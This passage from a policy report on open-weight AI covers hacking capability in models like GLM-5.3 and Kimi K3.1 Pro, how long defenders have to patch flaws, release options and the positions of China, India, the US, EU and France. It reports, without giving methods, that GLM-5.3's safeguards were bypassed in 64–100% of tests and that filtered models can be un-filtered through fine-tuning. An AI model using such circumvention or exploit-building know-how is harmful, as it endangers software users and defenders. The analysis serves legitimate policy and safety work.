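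There are two likely reasons. First, hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the new filter could not remove what K3 had already learned.

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that if every developer uses the latest open model as its baseline, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates this. By Moonshot's count, it scored no higher on the same test than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, but 48 points higher than Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. Moonshot says it aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but that frontier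 moves whenever a closed model improves. A fixed baseline, such as the models that anyone could download in January 2026, would show the growth. Reviewers would still need to allow for better defences, as the framework's third and fifth steps require.

### How long do defenders have?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without human help. The company gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The length of the defenders' head start depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

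In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put open models six to seven months behind in hacking. Counting from April, that suggests open models would match Mythos Preview in October or November.

Open-weight models caught up sooner in at least one important skill, hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released its weights about two weeks later. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but the US government's AI testing centre had separately assessed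 GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The estimates vary with what researchers measure:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | The leading ones since January | 4 months on average |
| Separate hacking skills (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
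| Combined hacking index (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Building exploits (Anthropic, September 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Close to a model less than 5 months older |

Planners cannot use an average gap to predict when a particular ability will become public. If open models trail by two months on one skill, six on another and ten on a third, the average of six months is wrong for two of the three. The gap also describes past releases, and one developer can change it by concentrating on a single skill. AISI cautioned in July that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April.

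Participants in Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws, Fasano and colleagues report, but the people who maintain the software still have to fix each one. Suppose, for illustration, that they could repair 100 a month. Fixing 10,000 flaws would then take more than eight years, and finishing in seven months would require over 1,400 repairs a month. Maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, but a head start of five to seven months is probably too short to fix everything.

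A published security fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Defenders therefore have to deliver updates faster as well as write fixes faster.

None of this proves that open models have caused serious attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence, because a month is a short time and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

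According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert has also argued that attackers need computing power and tools as well as the weights. The need for tools is an obstacle for amateurs, but computing costs are less of one. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with closed models of similar ability. A model like GLM-5.3 therefore probably makes serious attacks easier for professional criminals and state agencies, and it gives defenders with small budgets the same help.

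### Do open datasets carry the same risk?

Releasing most datasets does not make serious misuse more likely. Nobody can learn to build a weapon from crop records or recordings of Tigrinya speech. Leaked health records can harm the people in them, but that is a privacy problem rather than a dangerous capability.

Datasets that concentrate dangerous knowledge are an exception. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, they mainly used text about biological threats and the ability to look such text up. A well-organised public dataset of such text could help an attacker undo the filtering on an open model, and nobody could recall it. One of the datasets behind their filter, which contains 24,453 biology documents, is available only to people who register. The evidence is indirect because the experiment avoided truly dangerous material, but it supports treating a small class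 of biological data separately.

Open data can make models safer. If a developer publishes its training data, as the DPGA requires, outsiders can check for material that its filters missed. O'Brien and colleagues published their training data, filtering code and models.

### Between open and closed

Developers have several options short of either keeping a model closed or releasing everything at once.

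Staged release means offering a model to a limited group, or through the developer's own service, before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's safeguards were still weak after the delay. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. A longer delay would give defenders more time to repair software, but safeguards that depend on the model refusing requests will remain easy to remove.

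Testing before release works best when the testers also fine-tune the model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did. The DPG Standard does not specify such a test in its do-no-harm evidence. Outside testers can also take part. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government institutes examined the model while Moonshot was offering it only through its own services. The Decoder reported that they found Kimi K3 much worse than the leading American models at building exploits, but that its safeguards did not block such work. Moonshot still released the weights. Testing protects the public only if the developer has decided beforehand which results would stop the release.

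Under managed access, a company keeps the weights private and lets approved users run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company can then monitor users and shut out attackers, but it also decides who counts as a defender. A health ministry in a poor country may run old, vulnerable software and have no contact with either company, and nothing guarantees that it will be approved.

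## What do the main governments want?

China, India, the United States, the European Union and France all speak well of open-source AI. Their reasons have more to do with trade, independence and rivalry than with the evidence on misuse, and they disagree about the UN's role. The United States, for example, wants American open models to spread but wants the UN to have no role in governing AI.

| Government | What it says about open AI | What it wants from the UN | Where its conduct differs |
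|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI is an international public good, and countries should share open-source AI | An important role in governance, and help for developing countries | Set up its own AI organisation outside the UN; proposes licences for some open releases |
| India | Countries should adopt open-source AI where appropriate | Wider access to AI resources and shared digital systems | Keeps the code of its own identity system closed; gives tax breaks to foreign cloud companies |
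| United States | Open models have strategic value, and developers should decide what to release | No role in governing AI | Signed a summit declaration that favours open source; two House chairs want to curb Chinese open models |
| European Union | Open-source AI deserves lighter rules, except for models with systemic risk | An independent scientific baseline | Its main test for systemic risk can miss capable open models |
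| France | Open AI serves the public interest | Cooperation that builds on existing UN agreements | Sought far more money for private data centres than for public-interest AI |

### China

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution proposed by China on building AI capacity. It asks states to help developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure, and to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". "Open" here refers to markets, not model weights. This wording serves China's interests because Chinese companies cannot freely buy advanced American chips.

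A year later, China addressed open models more directly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called AI "an international public good" and presented its proposals as a way to deliver on the Global Digital Compact. The plan included a cross-border open-source community, according to Zhang and Chen's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). In July 2026, China's planning ministry and other departments followed with measures in eight areas, including open-source development, data and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

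In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, given on the day that plan came out, Xi (2026) urged countries to encourage open source and to recognise "the important role of the United Nations". His specific pledges were more modest. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, but Xi did not promise that any model would be open. Spread over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, the training comes to seven or eight places per country per year.

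Chinese companies have supplied the models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Experts at a July 2026 discussion suggested that China had built capacity abroad more through these releases than through diplomatic commitments (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). They also noticed Chinese companies moving to staged releases under commercial pressure.

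Xi supports the UN, but China is also building its own institution, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries have signed its founding agreement, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the organisation as running alongside the UN's work rather than within it.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Weights that DeepSeek published last year would therefore stay outside the controls, but the exemption does not cover a new model that contains a listed technology. According to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new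 open releases, which companies would receive more or less on filing, and easier technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Under the draft, companies would not need an export licence to sell foreigners access to the same models through an app or website. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company will therefore need more paperwork to publish a listed model's weights than to sell the model as a closed service.

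Automatic licensing is a light burden, but officials would learn of a release in advance and have a procedure they could tighten later. Hacking is the most likely reason to tighten it. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general-purpose model can do both, so the draft's effect depends largely on whether officials treat such a model as a listed technology. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that in July officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

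### India

India came to the subject through digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems that agencies and companies can build services on, such as digital identity and payments. In 2023, when India held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, the group's leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for these systems. India also offered to host a global repository of them and proposed an alliance to help poorer countries pay for and run them.

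Public infrastructure of this kind need not be a digital public good. The G20 leaders agreed only that it can use open standards and open-source software. India has not published the source code of Aadhaar, its national identity system. But MOSIP, an identity platform developed in Bangalore for other countries, is open source, and any government can adapt it. A UN programme that supported India's approach could therefore still leave countries with closed systems.

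India applied similar ideas to AI at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's declaration encourages countries to adopt open-source and other publicly accessible AI "where appropriate". It also takes note of a voluntary platform, the Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. The 91 signatories included China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and the United Kingdom. Governments that disagree on much of AI policy could all sign because the declaration is not binding.

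Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) criticise the declaration in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*. Both have long worked for the digital commons, resources that a community creates and governs together. They contrast the declaration with recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, that oblige governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets. They also point out that India's 2026–27 budget gave tax breaks to foreign companies building data centres. They argue that the declaration is symbolic at best, and at worst helps large companies take open resources without giving anything back.

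They are right that it contains no firm commitments. Their second charge is harder to prove, because companies were freely using open data and software long before the summit. Chandrasekhar and Ávila want public money to go to the people who maintain open resources, and licences to require users to contribute something in return. But a licence that charged AI companies for using a community's recordings would break the rule in the DPGA's DPG Standard that anyone may use the data for any purpose, so a dataset designed to prevent exploitation could fail to qualify as a digital public good.

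### The United States

The US government has supported open weights under both President Biden and President Trump. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting models with widely available weights. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if the risks grew. When the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, it exempted open weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

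President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 goes further and encourages open models. The Action Plan argues that these models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the global standard in some areas of business and research, so the United States should lead in them. It leaves developers to decide whether to release a model openly. It also calls for giving universities and start-ups easier access to the computing power that open projects depend on.

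The same plan accuses the UN and other international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and yielding to Chinese influence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Washington did send an official to the Global Dialogue in July, but only a working-level one. Her speech stressed adoption and economic growth.

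These positions are consistent. The administration wants foreign developers to build on American models, and it can pursue that through companies and allies. A UN programme would probably give China a say in which models to promote, and Chinese open models would be strong candidates on price and uptake.

Competition from those models now worries Congress. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare these models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They add that models are harder to trace, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one. The chairs speak for their committees, not for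 the administration.

The committees' best evidence comes from the companies. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

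The two chairs want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would not address another danger described in their report, that anyone can remove the safeguards from a capable hacking model for a few thousand dollars. An attacker could do the same to an equally capable American model.

### The European Union and France

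The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model qualifies only if its weights are public and its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. Commission guidance rules out licences that restrict users above a certain size, so Llama 3.1 fails the EU's test as well as the DPGA's.

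The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must then test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six:

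| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, largest version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the R1 model that alarmed American companies in early 2025, falls well below the compute threshold because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion weights for each token. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. It will need that power if developers keep making models more capable without using more computation. Even then, most of the duties help only if the developer carries them out before release, because reporting an incident does not take back weights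 that others have already downloaded.

Tanner and colleagues report that the EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline at the Global Dialogue in Geneva and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU did not make open models its main theme.

France has put more money and diplomatic effort into openness. It hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive and safe. The statement also acknowledged the Global Digital Compact and promised support for digital public goods. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, though neither objected to open models. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the summit, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

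At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that supports open datasets, open tools and ways of holding AI systems to account. Governments, charities and companies, including Google, pledged an initial $400 million towards a target of $2.5 billion over five years. At the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of largely private investment in French AI infrastructure, more than 250 times the initial pledges to Current AI.

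France also chaired the G7, a group of rich democracies, in 2026. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted a G7 open-source initiative among the summer's successes, but it was a small part of the year's diplomacy. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June, their talks on AI dealt mainly with children's safety, supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incident reports. The AI company heads whom France invited to lunch with the leaders included those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

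### Limits on frontier weights

None of these five has made banning open frontier weights its policy at the UN. The EU regulates the most capable open models without forbidding their release. China's draft comes closest to a limit, because officials could refuse a licence for a listed technology, but it also provides for automatic approval of open releases. The NTIA left room for restrictions if the evidence changed. The evidence has changed since 2024, most clearly on hacking, and the Trump administration has responded with voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licences.

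Any UN position on frontier weights would therefore lack a major sponsor for strict limits and face American opposition to any UN role. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would produce much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

### The choice for developing countries

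In practice, many developing countries have to choose between a closed American service and an open Chinese model. A health ministry that builds a patient helpline on an American service gets a strong model without buying chips, but the company can raise the price and the US government can intervene. Several countries in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, have sought reassurance about access to frontier models since the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

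With a Chinese open-weight model, the ministry keeps its copy whatever Beijing decides, but later versions may come on worse terms. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The ministry must also check how the model behaves on sensitive subjects and whether it is secure. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security flaws and the party's ideology, even if nobody in Beijing acts. The leverage argument is stronger for updates and support than for a copy already on the ministry's servers. Switching could still be slow. DoorDash, which has far more engineers than most health ministries, expects to need six months to switch one model.

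Some governments are trying to widen the choice of models. Chatham House points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for them in local currencies. Countries that work together can share chips and staff that none could afford alone, though they are unlikely to match the best American or Chinese models soon. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed that countries agree by 2027 on a minimum set of common terms, risk categories and tests in many languages. A health ministry could then compare an American model with a Chinese one in the language its patients speak.
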